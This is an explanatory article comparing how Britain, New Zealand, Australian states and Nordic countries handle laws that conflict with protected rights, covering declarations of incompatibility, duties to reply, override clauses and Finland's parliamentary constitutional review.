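The response to the Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023 has been much slower. The Act offered conditional immunity from prosecution for killings and other crimes committed during the conflict. A Northern Irish judge declared several parts of it incompatible in February 2024, and in July the new Labour government dropped the appeal against those declarations. Ministers then proposed a remedial order as a stopgap, alongside a bill to replace much of the Act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *NI Troubles Bill must improve to secure public support* criticises ministers for justifying the order as urgent and then failing to act quickly. According to the Northern Ireland Office's *Bill to deliver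 truth for victims and better protections for veterans* (2026), the House of Lords was due to hold its first full debate on the replacement bill on 2 December 2026.

The same judge also used a stronger power, refusing to apply the immunity provisions because they breached the Windsor Framework, a part of the United Kingdom's settlement with the European Union after Brexit that protects certain rights in Northern Ireland. The Court of Appeal agreed, and the government appealed that point to the Supreme Court. A court can therefore apply both weak-form and strong-form review to a statute in a single lawsuit.

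### The record since 2000

The Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025) lists every declaration between 2 October 2000 and 31 July 2025. There were 63.

| Position at 31 July 2025 | Declarations |
|---|---|
| A higher court overturned the declaration | 13 |
| Parliament had already amended the law when the court ruled | 5 |
| A minister changed the law by remedial order | 11 |
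| Parliament or ministers changed the law by other legislation | 16 |
| The government took various other measures | 1 |
| An appeal was still possible | 4 |
| The government had proposed a remedial order | 6 |
| The government was considering its response | 7 |

The ministry describes 46 declarations as fully addressed, but higher courts had overturned 13 of them. A better measure excludes those. Of the 50 declarations that had not been overturned, 27 led to new legislation, and in five more cases the law had already changed. Another 17 were outstanding.

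The outstanding declarations of incompatibility come from only seven cases, so their number makes the problem look worse than it is. Twelve concern either the Northern Ireland legacy Act or the Illegal Migration Act 2023, both of which the Labour government set out to undo. Another came from a case brought by a worker named Mercer, who challenged the lack of protection for strikers against punishment short of dismissal. Ministers were already amending the law in response.

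The table lists no refusals, but ministers can also refuse by considering a ruling indefinitely. More than four years after the 2021 ruling on gender recognition, the ministry reported only that the government "will consider" how to address it. The response to a 2023 ruling on the rights of people in mobile homes had got only as far as "exploring options", and neither statute had changed.

### Prisoner voting

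The one declaration that led to "various measures" concerned prisoners' right to vote. The Representation of the People Act 1983 bars convicted prisoners from voting while in custody. In *Hirst v United Kingdom (No 2)* (2005), the Strasbourg court held that a ban covering almost all of them, regardless of their crime or sentence, breached the Convention. A Scottish court declared the ban incompatible in *Smith v Scott* in January 2007.

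Governments of both main parties put off responding. In November 2010 the Strasbourg court gave Britain a six-month deadline to propose legislation. The prime minister, David Cameron, said the thought of giving prisoners the vote made him "physically ill", and in February 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban. A parliamentary committee recommended in 2013 that prisoners serving a year or less should be able to vote, but the government did not act. In 2014 and 2015 the court found further violations affecting more than a thousand prisoners, but awarded them no compensation.

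In 2017 the government offered a compromise: it would let prisoners vote while on temporary release and make sure that newly sentenced prisoners knew they were losing the vote. Ministers expected the temporary release change to affect about a hundred people at a time. The Committee of Ministers, in which European governments supervise compliance with Strasbourg's judgments, accepted the offer and closed the case in December 2018. The ban in the 1983 Act remains. Scotland has since given prisoners serving a year or less a vote in its own elections.

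Parliament mostly got its way on the ban on prisoner voting, but it took thirteen years. It never passed a law to reject the declaration, because it only had to leave the old law in place. Canada's Supreme Court struck down a similar ban in 2002, and the federal Parliament could not use the notwithstanding clause to restore it because the clause doesn't cover the right to vote.

### The pressure from Strasbourg

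British law does not require a response to a declaration, but Article 46 of the Convention requires the United Kingdom to implement Strasbourg judgments against it. If the law stays unchanged, the claimant can go to Strasbourg with a senior British court's finding that the law breaches the Convention. Kavanagh thinks the claimant would very probably win, so a government that ignores a declaration often only delays the change and pays for another lawsuit. The Belmarsh detainees went to Strasbourg, and in 2009 the court there agreed that the government had detained most of them unlawfully and awarded them the compensation they could not get in Britain.

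The threat of an adverse ruling from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg can matter even if such rulings are rare. According to the Ministry of Justice, the court gave 573 judgments in British cases up to the end of 2024 and found violations in 331, but only one of those violations came in 2024. Few of the 63 declarations of incompatibility led to long disputes with the court.

But a determined government can resist the pressure, as the prisoners found. The Committee of Ministers can keep a case open and ask for progress reports, but it can't amend a British statute. It is still supervising a group of judgments on investigations into killings in Northern Ireland, and the earliest of those judgments became final in 2001.

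Strasbourg cannot fully explain the high rate of compliance, because British politicians often gain popularity by attacking rulings in favor of prisoners, terrorism suspects and migrants. Kavanagh attributes much of this compliance to comity, a habit of mutual respect between courts and Parliament. Ministers also expected to comply from the start. During the debates on the Act, Home Secretary Jack Straw predicted that governments of any party would accept declarations in the "overwhelming majority" of cases.

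### Bills without a compatibility statement

Parliament can also legislate against Convention rights before any court has ruled. Under section 19, the minister in charge of a bill must state in writing either that it is compatible with Convention rights or that the minister cannot say this but the government wishes to proceed anyway. Under government guidance, ministers should make a statement of compatibility only if the bill is more likely than not to survive a challenge. Such a statement, like the one the minister made for the Northern Ireland legacy bill, is therefore a prediction that may be wrong.

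Ministers have proceeded with at least five bills without a positive statement. Kavanagh gives the number as four in one place and two in another.

| Bill | The difficulty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Local Government Bill (2000) | The House of Lords had voted to keep a ban on councils promoting homosexuality | The bill became law, and Parliament repealed the ban for England and Wales in 2003 |
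| Communications Bill (2002) | It banned political advertising on television and radio | British and Strasbourg judges later upheld the ban |
| House of Lords Reform Bill (2012) | Prisoners would have had no vote for the new elected members | The government abandoned the bill |
| Illegal Migration Bill (2023) | It required the removal of most people who arrived without permission | The bill became law, a court declared core provisions incompatible, and Parliament repealed most of it in 2025 |
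| Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Bill (2023) | It required courts to treat Rwanda as a safe country for asylum seekers | The bill became law in 2024, and Parliament repealed it in 2025 |

The UK Human Rights Blog's *Lords Reform Bill incompatible with human rights law, says Deputy Prime Minister* (2012) explains that prisoner voting caused the incompatibility. The bill was about reforming the House of Lords, but it would have copied the House of Commons voting rules that the European Court of Human Rights had condemned.

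The Rwanda bill came closest to a Canadian responsive override. In November 2023 the Supreme Court blocked the government's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, because there was a real risk that Rwanda would return refugees to countries where they faced persecution. Within weeks the home secretary, James Cleverly, introduced the bill without a statement that it was compatible with Convention rights. It required judges to accept that Rwanda was safe and switched off several parts of the Human Rights Act, including section 3. Section 4 still applied, so judges could declare the law incompatible but could do little else. Unlike a Canadian override, the law had no expiry date, and it ended only because a new government opposed it.

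### Proposals to change the Act

The last serious attempt to rewrite the Act was the Conservative government's Bill of Rights Bill of 2022, which ministers dropped in 2023. According to a UK government memorandum on the bill, judges would have stopped straining the words of statutes to make them compatible with human rights and would have declared them incompatible instead. This would have shifted power back to Parliament, because laws like the one in *Ghaidan* would have stayed as they were until Parliament acted.

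The Labour government says it is committed to the Convention but wants other European governments to agree to changes in how it applies to migration. At home, it is trying to influence judges through ordinary legislation. Rowe (2026), in *Requalifying Article 8*, describes the Immigration and Asylum Bill as the third government attempt, after those in 2012 and 2014, to change how judges apply Article 8, which protects private and family life. The bill would define family life as normally meaning close relatives who live together, according to Legit.ng's *UK Lists Family Circumstances That Would Affect Some Migrants' Deportation Cases*. It passed its second reading in the Commons in July 2026 by a majority of 174.

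In October 2026, the government proposed further amendments, including one that would require courts to consider how often and for how long a parent has been in contact with a child. The campaign group Liberty, in *The Immigration and Asylum Bill risks weakening our right to family life*, warns that the bill affects much more than migration. Unlike with an override, Parliament would leave the right in place and tell judges how to weigh it. Unless the bill excludes section 3, judges will have to read these instructions compatibly with the Convention where they can.

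The opposition parties on the right want to go much further. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised that her party would leave the Convention and repeal the Human Rights Act. Nigel Farage's Reform UK had made a similar promise that August, with a British bill of rights to replace the Act. If a replacement kept declarations of incompatibility, British judges would make them without Strasbourg's support, as New Zealand's judges do.

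## How do New Zealand and Australia protect rights without letting courts strike down laws?

New Zealand has no equivalent of the European Court of Human Rights. Someone who wins a declaration can complain to a United Nations committee, but its views do not bind the government, so the result depends on Parliament. New Zealand therefore shows fairly well what a declaration can achieve by itself. Australia has no national bill of rights, but the Australian Capital Territory, Victoria and Queensland have passed their own. Victoria and Queensland also let legislators override rights, as Canada does.

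### Four sections of the New Zealand Act

In 1985 the justice minister, Geoffrey Palmer, proposed a bill of rights that courts could enforce against Parliament. He could not win enough support, and five years later Parliament passed a weaker version as an ordinary statute. In the New Zealand Parliament's *New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990*, four sections deal with laws that conflict with the protected rights:

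- Section 4 forbids courts to treat an enactment as invalid, or refuse to apply it, only because it is inconsistent with the Act.
- Section 5 permits reasonable limits on rights that the state can justify in a free and democratic society.
- Section 6 tells courts to prefer a meaning consistent with the rights wherever an enactment "can be given" one.
- Section 7 requires the Attorney-General to tell Parliament about any provision in a new bill that appears inconsistent with the rights.

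The Supreme Court worked out the usual order for applying sections 4, 5 and 6 of the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act in *R v Hansen* (2007). The law presumed that anyone with a certain amount of cannabis was a dealer "until the contrary is proved". The judges first took the natural meaning of the words, which put the burden of proof on the defendant. Most of them then decided that this unjustifiably limited the presumption of innocence under section 5. They looked for another meaning under section 6, and the defendant suggested that "proved" could mean merely raising a doubt. British judges had accepted a similar argument, but the New Zealand judges thought it stretched the word too far. They therefore applied the law as it stood, as section 4 required.

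New Zealand courts have since been bolder in interpreting statutes to protect rights. In *Fitzgerald v R* (2021), a mentally ill man had received the maximum sentence of seven years for kissing a stranger in the street, because it was his third "strike". The statute required judges to impose the maximum "despite any other enactment". The Supreme Court nevertheless interpreted it as not requiring sentences that breached the right against disproportionately severe punishment.

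Regulations have less protection than acts of Parliament, because judges presume that Parliament did not authorize ministers to breach rights without justification. The Otago Daily Times' *Puberty blocker restrictions for gender-diverse youth overturned by High Court* reports that a judge set aside regulations against new prescriptions of these drugs, partly because they discriminated unlawfully. If Parliament had put the same ban in a statute, the judge could not have set it aside.

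### How courts created the declaration

The Bill of Rights Act contained no power to declare a statute inconsistent with rights, and the courts took 25 years to make a formal declaration. Arthur Taylor, a prisoner, challenged a 2010 law that barred all sentenced prisoners from voting. Previously, only those serving three years or more had lost the vote. The Attorney-General had warned Parliament under section 7 that the wider ban breached the right to vote, but Parliament passed the law anyway.

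In 2015 the High Court declared the ban inconsistent with the Act. The government appealed, arguing mainly that courts had no power to make such a declaration. In November 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against it by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that the Act applies to the legislature as well as to officials, and that courts ordinarily provide a remedy when someone breaches a right. Section 4 forbids judges to disregard a statute but does not stop them from saying that the statute breaches rights. The two dissenters thought that a declaration without legal effect was not a real remedy, and that courts should make such declarations only if Parliament had provided for them.

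Janet McLean (2019), in *Attorney-General v Taylor*, describes the declaration's effect as "hortatory", because section 4 still prevents courts from invalidating the law. The prisoners had also sought a stronger remedy. Geddis (2018), in *New Zealand’s Supreme Court Considers Prisoner Voting*, explains that a few "reserved" provisions of the Electoral Act have special protection against amendment. If the ban had amended one of them, it would have needed the support of 75 percent of MPs or a majority in a referendum, and the court could have considered whether it was invalid. Four of the five judges decided that the ban had not amended a reserved provision.

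In 2020, Parliament gave the vote back to prisoners serving less than three years. It had no duty to respond to the declaration, which was not the only influence on the change. A Labour-led government had replaced the National-led one that defended the ban, and in 2019 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, had also recommended a change. Under a later National-led government, Parliament restored the total ban in December 2025.

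### The duty to reply

In 2022 Parliament amended the Act to set out what happens after a declaration. Once all appeals are over, the Attorney-General has six sitting days to notify the House of Representatives. The minister responsible for the law then has six months to report the government's response. The House can shorten or extend that deadline.

The amendment requires only the notice and the report. Under the House's own rules, a select committee also considers the declaration and makes recommendations, and MPs debate the government's response. These rules are easier to change than a statute.

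### Make It 16

Make It 16, a group campaigning for a lower voting age, provided the first test. New Zealand law protects people from age discrimination from the age of 16, but they cannot vote until 18. According to *Make It 16 Incorporated v Attorney-General* (2023), a summary by the law firm Franks Ogilvie, the Court of Appeal found the age limit unjustified but declined to issue a declaration because it considered the issue too political.

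On 21 November 2022, New Zealand's Supreme Court declared the voting age of 18 inconsistent with the Bill of Rights Act. The government had a decent textual argument, since section 12 of the Act guarantees the vote only to citizens aged 18 or over. The majority answered that section 12 sets a minimum guarantee and doesn't excuse the state from justifying the exclusion of younger people. They cautiously declared that the inconsistency "had not been justified", which left the government free to offer a better justification later.

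Jacinda Ardern, the prime minister, promised the same day to put a bill lowering the age to a vote in Parliament. The New Zealand Government's *Government Response to Declaration of Inconsistency* describes how the government narrowed that promise. The Attorney-General notified the House of the declaration on 12 December, and in May 2023 a majority of the Justice Committee recommended a voting age of 16 in local elections and further investigation for parliamentary ones. Ministers accepted that the inconsistency should end as far as possible. But the parliamentary voting age is a reserved provision, and they did not have the support of the 75 percent of MPs needed to change it in Parliament. They left that change to a future Parliament and promised a bill only for local elections, which needed an ordinary majority.

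The government introduced a bill to lower the voting age for local elections, but lost the October 2023 election before it could pass. According to the NZ Herald's *Prisoner voting ban shows how few parliamentary power checks there are*, the new National-led government ended the bill. The voting age is still 18 in both local and general elections. Reserving the voting age was meant to stop governments from manipulating the electorate, but in this case the rule made it harder to extend the vote to people whom the court thought the law wrongly excluded. Reservation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the local elections bill wasn't subject to it and still failed.

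National and its ally ACT had both voted for the new procedure. The NZ Herald noted at the time of the ruling that the government had to respond to a declaration but did not have to legislate, so by that standard everyone had followed the rules.

### Declarations since then

The Supreme Court of New Zealand made its next declarations in *Attorney-General v Chisnall* (2025), which concerned people whom the state can detain or supervise after their sentences end because they might commit serious sexual or violent crimes again. Four of the five judges declared that two detention schemes punish people twice for the same offence. The Court of Appeal's earlier declarations had also covered supervision without detention.

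The government asked the judges to say that the limit "has not been justified", the wording used in the voting-age case. They chose "is not justified" instead, because the government had failed to meet its burden of justifying the detention and because the fault lay largely in what the statutes did or didn't provide. They also included more detail than the government wanted, since the declaration was the main remedy Mark Chisnall would get.

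The case gave Parliament a fairly clear guide to repairing the law. The New Zealand Law Society's *Notice of declarations of inconsistency* (2026) summarizes what the judges thought an acceptable scheme would need: the least restrictive measures that protect the public, conditions that minimize the punitive effect, and compulsory rehabilitation. The Society asked MPs for wholesale reform and, in the meantime, a quick amendment to stop courts from detaining people under schemes that did not exist when they were sentenced. The Justice Committee reported in April 2026, according to the list of its reports in charitydata.co.nz's *Justice*. It will be hard to credit any reform to the declarations alone, because the government had asked the Law Commission to review these laws in 2021, and the Commission recommended a new act in 2025.

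Ministers responded more bluntly when a High Court judge declared the ban on displaying gang insignia in public inconsistent with the Bill of Rights. The man who sought the declaration had been convicted over a cap bearing a gang's name. The Attorney-General had acknowledged the inconsistency before the law took effect. In the Otago Daily Times' *High Court finds gang patch ban inconsistent with Bill of Rights*, the justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, says that the government will take advice but that "the legislation will not be changing". He said this before the formal process had begun.

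The most recent declaration affects far more people. In May 2025 Parliament cancelled dozens of pay equity claims, which let workers in mostly female occupations argue that employers underpay them because of their sex, and tightened the rules for new ones. The Public Service Association's *Govt's pay equity defence 'cynical and opportunistic', unions tell High Court* (2026) says ministers rushed the law through without a select committee or a regulatory impact statement. The government called the changes good-faith reform. Reuters' *New Zealand court rules government's pay equity overhaul violated women's rights* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 Justice Paul Radich ruled that the changes unjustifiably discriminated against women and warranted a formal declaration. The duty to reply will begin only when the time for appeals has passed.

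Three months earlier, the Attorney-General had argued in the New Zealand Government's *Speech to the Law Association* (2026) that significant policy choices belong to Parliament and that courts should resist attempts to relitigate them. A declaration leaves those choices with Parliament, but the speech suggests that ministers may see it as an intrusion, which would make a cooperative reply less likely.

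### The three Australian statutes

The Australian acts borrow from Britain and Canada, and all three have required a reply to declarations from the start.

| | ACT, Human Rights Act 2004 | Victoria, Charter of Human Rights and Responsibilities Act 2006 | Queensland, Human Rights Act 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive duty | Read laws compatibly with rights where possible, consistently with their purpose | The same | The same, and otherwise choose the most compatible meaning |
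| Declaration | Supreme Court may declare a law incompatible, and the law stays in force | Supreme Court may declare that it cannot read a law consistently, and the law stays in force | Supreme Court may declare a law incompatible, and the law stays in force |
| Reply | Attorney-General, within six months | Responsible minister, within six months | Responsible minister, within six months |
| Override clause | None, because an ordinary law is enough | Yes, in exceptional circumstances | Yes, in exceptional circumstances |
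| Expiry of an override | Not applicable | Five years, renewable | Five years, renewable |

Australian courts have hardly used the declaration. The ACT's Supreme Court issued one in November 2010 against a rule that made it hard for people charged with murder to get bail. The government replied, and the rule stayed in the Bail Act.

In *Momcilovic v The Queen* (2011), the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, set aside Victoria's only declaration of inconsistency. Vera Momcilovic had been convicted of drug trafficking after police found methylamphetamine in her apartment. Her partner said the drugs were his, but Victorian law treated her as possessing any drugs in premises she occupied unless she persuaded the court otherwise. The state's Court of Appeal could not reconcile this rule with the presumption of innocence, so it upheld her conviction and declared the inconsistency.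 The High Court also quashed the conviction.

The seven High Court judges split over whether courts could make these declarations. The Australian constitution separates judicial power from other kinds, and most of the judges thought that telling a government its law breaches rights, with no effect on anyone's legal position, isn't a judicial task. Three found Victoria's declaration power invalid. The other four upheld it because the separation applies less strictly to state courts than to federal ones. But two of those four said courts should rarely use the power in criminal cases, since it is awkward to uphold a conviction while declaring that the law behind it violates the defendant's rights. The power is also unavailable when a state court hears a matter under federal jurisdiction, which can happen simply because one party lives in another state, as Momcilovic did. Victorian judges can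 still make declarations in principle but have good reasons to avoid it, and no court in the state appears to have made another.

### Queensland's overrides

In Queensland the override has mattered much more than the declaration. The Human Rights Act lists war, a state of emergency and an exceptional threat to public safety as examples of when Parliament might override rights. The minister must explain to Parliament why the circumstances are exceptional. Parliament has used the power in at least four acts, all affecting children accused or convicted of crimes.

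The Labor government that had passed the Human Rights Act was the first to override it. In March 2023 it made breaching bail a crime for children and let courts declare some of them serious repeat offenders, which exposes them to tougher sentences. That August it overrode the Act again so that the state could hold children in police cells and adult prisons. Weeks earlier, the state had failed to show the Supreme Court a lawful basis for keeping three children in police cells. The new law also validated past detentions. It was due to expire at the end of 2026, when the government expected to have more room in youth detention centers.

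Queensland's conservative Liberal National Party won power in October 2024 after promising "adult crime, adult time". In December it made children liable to adult sentences for 13 offences, with mandatory life imprisonment for murder, and in May 2025 it added 20 more offences. The Attorney-General, Deb Frecklington, acknowledged that the 2024 law would punish children more than community safety required, but said the state of youth crime justified overriding Queensland's Human Rights Act.

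When Queensland's Parliament overrides the Human Rights Act, the Act no longer applies to the provisions covered, so judges can neither interpret them compatibly with rights nor declare them incompatible. The requirement to give reasons did lead to a candid admission, but Parliament passed the laws anyway. The "exceptional circumstances" used to justify overrides have lasted for years under governments of both parties, which makes them seem fairly ordinary. Victoria has used its own override clause more narrowly, for example in 2014 to keep a single prisoner, the mass murderer Julian Knight, from getting parole.

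### A national act for Australia

A government-appointed inquiry recommended an Australian human rights act in 2009, but the Labor government instead set up a parliamentary committee to examine bills. In May 2024 that committee also recommended an act and attached an example bill. The government has not introduced a bill. If it does, *Momcilovic* will be a bigger obstacle than it was in Victoria, because federal courts may exercise only judicial power. A national act might therefore have to omit declarations and rely on the interpretive duty and duties on officials.

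### Does a duty to reply change laws?

The evidence so far suggests that New Zealand's duty to respond to court declarations mostly produces replies rather than changes in the law. The country's clearest change in response to a declaration, on prisoner voting, came before the duty existed. The first declaration after it led to a committee report, a government response and an abandoned bill. Britain has no such duty, yet more than half of its declarations that survived appeal led to new legislation. The European Court of Human Rights and a stronger habit of compliance seem to matter more than a deadline. But there have been very few declarations outside Britain, and New Zealand's later ones came under a government already committed to the laws they concerned.

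A reply still has some value, since ministers must state whether they accept the court's finding and why they will not act on it. But that matters only if someone can hold them to account for a bad reason. Prisoners, 16-year-olds and the children in Queensland's police cells cannot vote, so Waldron's answer to the citizen who loses, that she had the same vote as everyone else, does not apply to them. The people who most need the reply therefore have the least power to punish a poor one. The women whose pay claims Parliament cancelled can vote, but the ruling in their favor came less than two weeks after a general election. National, which led the government that cancelled the claims, was on course to stay in power and may well write the reply.

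## Can a parliament check its own bills against the constitution?

New Zealand's Parliament passed its prisoner voting ban despite the Attorney-General's warning. In Finland, the government would normally have to change a bill or find a much larger majority for it after a similar warning from the Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta). The committee's members are serving members of parliament, yet the rest of parliament treats their reading of the constitution as binding. Finland has no constitutional court, and its ordinary courts rarely question the committee.

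### The Constitutional Law Committee

Parties hold seats on the Constitutional Law Committee roughly in proportion to their strength in parliament, so the governing parties usually have a majority. Members don't need legal training, although the chair traditionally has a law degree. The government identifies constitutional questions in its own bills, and the Speaker or another committee can also refer a bill to the committee. The committee cannot choose its cases or review a law that is already in force.

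The committee's secretaries, civil servants with legal backgrounds, decide which outside experts to consult on a bill. Most of the experts are professors of constitutional or public law. They submit written statements and answer questions, and the members then meet in private to discuss which views to adopt and settle the text of an opinion. Parliament has published the experts' statements since 2015. Verfassungsblog (2024) describes a tacit agreement that members set aside their party commitments when they join the committee, and a long-standing practice of following the experts. When the experts all agree, the committee in practice treats their view as decisive.

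Formally, Finland's Constitutional Law Committee decides whether parliament can pass a bill as an ordinary law by a simple majority. If it can't, the committee usually lists the changes that would remove the conflict with the constitution, and parliament makes them. Parliament's obligation to do so rests on custom, since no written rule makes the committee's opinions binding. Dahlberg and Kantola (2024), in *Tensions in Finland's ex ante constitutional review*, report that in 2022, when there were 328 government bills, the committee issued 87 opinions and required changes in 31 of them.

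The committee has also obstructed important government policies. In 2017 it found that Prime Minister Juha Sipilä's health care reform could not pass as drafted, partly because it would have forced regional authorities to move services into companies. His government resigned two years later with the reform unfinished. In March 2021 Sanna Marin's government withdrew a bill restricting people's movements during the pandemic after the committee found it too vague. The governing parties had a majority on the committee both times.

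### The courts and "evident conflict"

Until 2000, Finnish courts had to apply an act of parliament even if they considered it unconstitutional. Section 106 of the new constitution requires a court to give the constitution primacy if applying an act in the case before it "would be in evident conflict with the Constitution". The act stays on the statute book, and the court only declines to apply it in that case.

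A conflict is evident only if it is clear and not open to reasonable dispute. If the committee considered the same situation before the law passed and found no conflict, a court cannot normally find an evident one. It can if the case reveals a problem the committee missed when it considered the bill in the abstract.

In *Primacy provision of Section 106 of the Constitution*, a report for Finland's Human Rights Centre, Hirvi, Ahola and Rautio (2021) found ten final rulings of evident conflict with the constitution by November 2020. In at least 31 other cases, the court considered section 106 but found no evident conflict. All ten rulings concerned fundamental rights, and the judges disagreed in five. Two of the ten, both by the Supreme Court, concerned people who had missed a deadline for going to court to establish paternity.

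A ruling under section 106 can lead to a change in the law, though not always the change the litigant wants. In 2018 the Helsinki Court of Appeal held that punishing a man who had refused both military and civilian service would be discriminatory, because Jehovah's Witnesses were exempt but other conscientious objectors were not. The next year, parliament repealed the exemption.

Hirvi and her colleagues think the small number of rulings suggests that the committee does its job quite well. That may be so, but the test would keep the number low even if the committee did its job badly, because a court finds it hard to call a conflict evident once the committee has approved the bill. Most bills never reach the committee. The word "evident" can also make rights in treaties easier to enforce than the same rights in the constitution, because Finnish courts must refuse to apply a law that conflicts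 with European Union law or the European Convention on Human Rights, however arguable the conflict. Most Finnish scholars who have written on the question would remove the word, but a constitutional review committee decided in 2010 to keep it, partly because there had been so few cases.

### Exceptive acts

If the committee finds a conflict that the government won't remove, the bill can still pass as an exceptive act. This is a law that departs from the constitution without changing its text, and parliament must pass it with the majorities needed for an amendment. Section 73 sets out two ways to do this:

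- In the normal procedure, a simple majority votes to leave the bill until after the next general election. The new parliament must then approve it, unchanged in substance, by two-thirds of the votes cast.
- In the urgent procedure, five-sixths of the votes cast can declare the bill urgent. The same parliament can then pass it by two-thirds.

Once passed, an exceptive act ranks as an ordinary law. Section 106 doesn't normally apply to it, because the special procedure makes it lawful even though its content still conflicts with the constitution. But the committee said in 1998 that a court might reconsider after a long time, if the constitution or the committee's own interpretation had changed.

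Finland used exceptive acts mainly to bring treaties into domestic law. Since 2000, its constitutional principle has been to avoid new ones for purely national purposes unless there are compelling reasons. Any new ones should be as narrow as possible and preferably temporary. Exceptive acts can't interfere with the core of the constitution, such as the system of fundamental rights as a whole or parliament's position as the highest organ of state. Unlike Canada's notwithstanding clause, the procedure doesn't exempt any particular rights from being overridden.

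### The border security act

In autumn 2023 Finland accused Russia of sending asylum seekers across its eastern border to put pressure on the country. By December Finland had closed the land crossings, and the government then proposed a law for more serious situations. It would let the government, together with the president, stop accepting asylum applications along part of the border for up to a month at a time. With some exceptions, guards would turn people back, remove those who had already crossed, and direct them to a place where they could apply.

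The constitution forbids returning a foreigner to face the death penalty, torture or other degrading treatment, and its drafters meant the ban to be absolute. The government acknowledged that its bill conflicted with the constitution. The committee agreed in its opinion, Perustuslakivaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 26/2024 vp* (2024), because guards who removed people at once could not always protect them from these dangers. The committee therefore had to decide whether parliament could pass the bill as an exceptive act.

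The committee took evidence from eighteen legal scholars. It concluded that the bill was also incompatible with Finland's human rights treaties, and that no domestic procedure could cure a breach of international law. It strongly regretted how briefly the government had examined the alternatives. But it accepted that the law was necessary and that the exception was limited in relation to the constitution as a whole. Parliament could therefore use the special procedure if it added some form of review for people who had been removed. Another committee drafted one. The Constitutional Law Committee found that this still fell short of the effective legal protection that the constitution and the treaties require, but let the bill proceed.

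Parliament has now voted on the law three times. The table shows the final votes.

| Vote | For | Against | Five-sixths of those votes | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, original act | 167 | 31 | 165 | July 2025 |
| June 2025, first extension | 168 | 29 | 165 | End of 2026 |
| November 2026, second extension | 170 | 19 | 158 | End of 2028 |

The Fitzhugh's *Finnish lawmakers approve controversial law to turn away migrants* gives 167 votes as the minimum needed in 2024. That would be correct if all 200 members had voted, but section 73 counts only votes cast, so the government had two more than it needed. The fall in votes against the law in 2026 probably overstates the growth in support. Ten members were absent, according to LB.ua's *Фінляндія продовжила дію закону про безпеку кордону до кінця 2028 року* (2026), and Europa Press' *Finlandia amplia dos años la ley de seguridad fronteriza*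 reports that some of them were Social Democrats, whose party had not allowed them to depart from its position. Even if all ten had voted against the extension, it would have passed.

Each extension needed the same majorities as the original act because prolonging an exception widens it, as the committee explained in Perustuslakivaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 14/2025 vp* (2025), but a simple majority can narrow an exceptive act. The government had not yet used its power to stop accepting applications when the committee considered the first extension, but the committee accepted the argument that the law might deter Russia simply by being in force.

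In its 2025 opinion, the committee also took a broader view of what the state may do, arguing that a state whose sovereignty is in serious danger must be able to take necessary measures even if they appear to conflict with human rights treaties, provided that the treaties' drafters had not foreseen such a danger. Three members dissented. According to Kansan Uutiset's *Käännytyslain jatko etenee*, one of them, Johannes Yrttiaho of the Left Alliance, asked how many times parliament would extend the law and when an extreme exception would become normal. He also said that the committee had broken with its experts in 2024.

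### Does the majority judge itself?

Early review can prevent a violation before anyone suffers one. A British claimant may spend years in court to obtain a declaration that leaves the law in force, while a Finnish committee can have a faulty clause rewritten in a few weeks. Legislators can also fix a bill by redrafting it, which a court cannot do. The 31 opinions that required changes in 2022 are good evidence that such redrafting happens regularly, although they don't show how serious the problems were.

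One objection is that the committee's members belong to the parties that wrote the bill or want to defeat it. Dahlberg and Kantola interviewed 49 members, secretaries and experts and found that political pressure on the committee had grown. They attribute this to rights arguments spreading into more areas of policy, experts taking a more public role, and journalists taking more interest. The opposition can abuse the system too, by presenting a political dispute as a constitutional one to delay a bill. The committee tries to avoid votes, and Dahlberg and Kantola think the compromises this requires often make its reasoning incoherent. Their evidence comes from people inside the system, and 28 of the 49 were academic experts, who may notice interference by politicians more readily than their own influence.

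Fallon's condition for a second veto is that it must catch dangers the legislature misses. A committee of legislators will probably miss most of the same dangers as parliament, so in Finland a different perspective comes mainly from the professors. If the committee can set their advice aside when the government says national security is at stake, the check is weakest on the laws that threaten rights most. Waldron might reply that nobody elected the professors either, and that elected members should decide such a serious question themselves. The committee did at least make parliament openly acknowledge that it was departing from the constitution.

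Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's coalition held only a little over half the seats, though, so it needed most of the opposition to reach five-sixths for the border act. The governing majority was therefore not the only judge of its own bill. A five-sixths requirement protects minorities that have enough members of parliament to block a bill, but asylum seekers at the border have none.

These people also have difficulty getting help from the courts. The law gives them no ordinary right of appeal against removal, and section 106 doesn't normally apply to exceptive acts. If a case reached them, Finnish judges could still refuse to apply the law because it conflicted with European Union law or the European Convention. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, Yhdenvertaisuusvaltuutettu (2025), opposed the first extension, arguing that a national exceptive act cannot justify departing from either.

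### Sweden, Norway and Denmark

In Sweden, the Council on Legislation, made up of current or retired judges from the two highest courts, examines important bills before parliament votes, but its advice is not binding. In 2018 the council strongly criticized a bill that let some young people stay in Sweden to finish school after the authorities had rejected their asylum claims, but parliament passed it anyway. Some migration courts refused to apply part of the law until a higher court held that they could apply it. Sweden's council is more independent than Finland's committee, but it has less power to change a bill.

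Swedish courts can also refuse to apply an unconstitutional law. Until 2011 they could do this to an act of parliament only if the error was "manifest", a condition much like Finland's requirement of an "evident" conflict. Sweden then removed the condition, largely because courts could set aside a law that breached European Union law without finding a manifest error. It also added a reminder to the constitution that parliament is the foremost representative of the people. Hirvi and her colleagues think the same reasoning could have led Finland to change its own rule.

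Norwegian courts have reviewed laws since the nineteenth century, but the constitution did not expressly give them this power until 2015. In a 1976 case the Supreme Court said that it would review laws affecting personal liberty strictly and defer more to parliament on economic rights. Even so, in 2010 it held by six votes to five that a tax on shipping companies was unconstitutionally retroactive. Parliament can also ask the Supreme Court for a legal opinion before acting, though it rarely does. In 2021 the court advised that a simple majority was enough for parliament to accept a package of European railway rules.

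Danish courts claim the same power but have used it against a statute only once. In 1996 the Danish parliament cut off public funding to several named schools linked to the Tvind organization and barred them from challenging the decision in the ordinary way. The Supreme Court held in 1999 that parliament had in effect decided a legal dispute, which was a job for the courts. Denmark has no equivalent of Sweden's council or Finland's committee, so lawyers at the Ministry of Justice do most of the checking before a bill reaches parliament. Those lawyers work for the government that proposes the bill.

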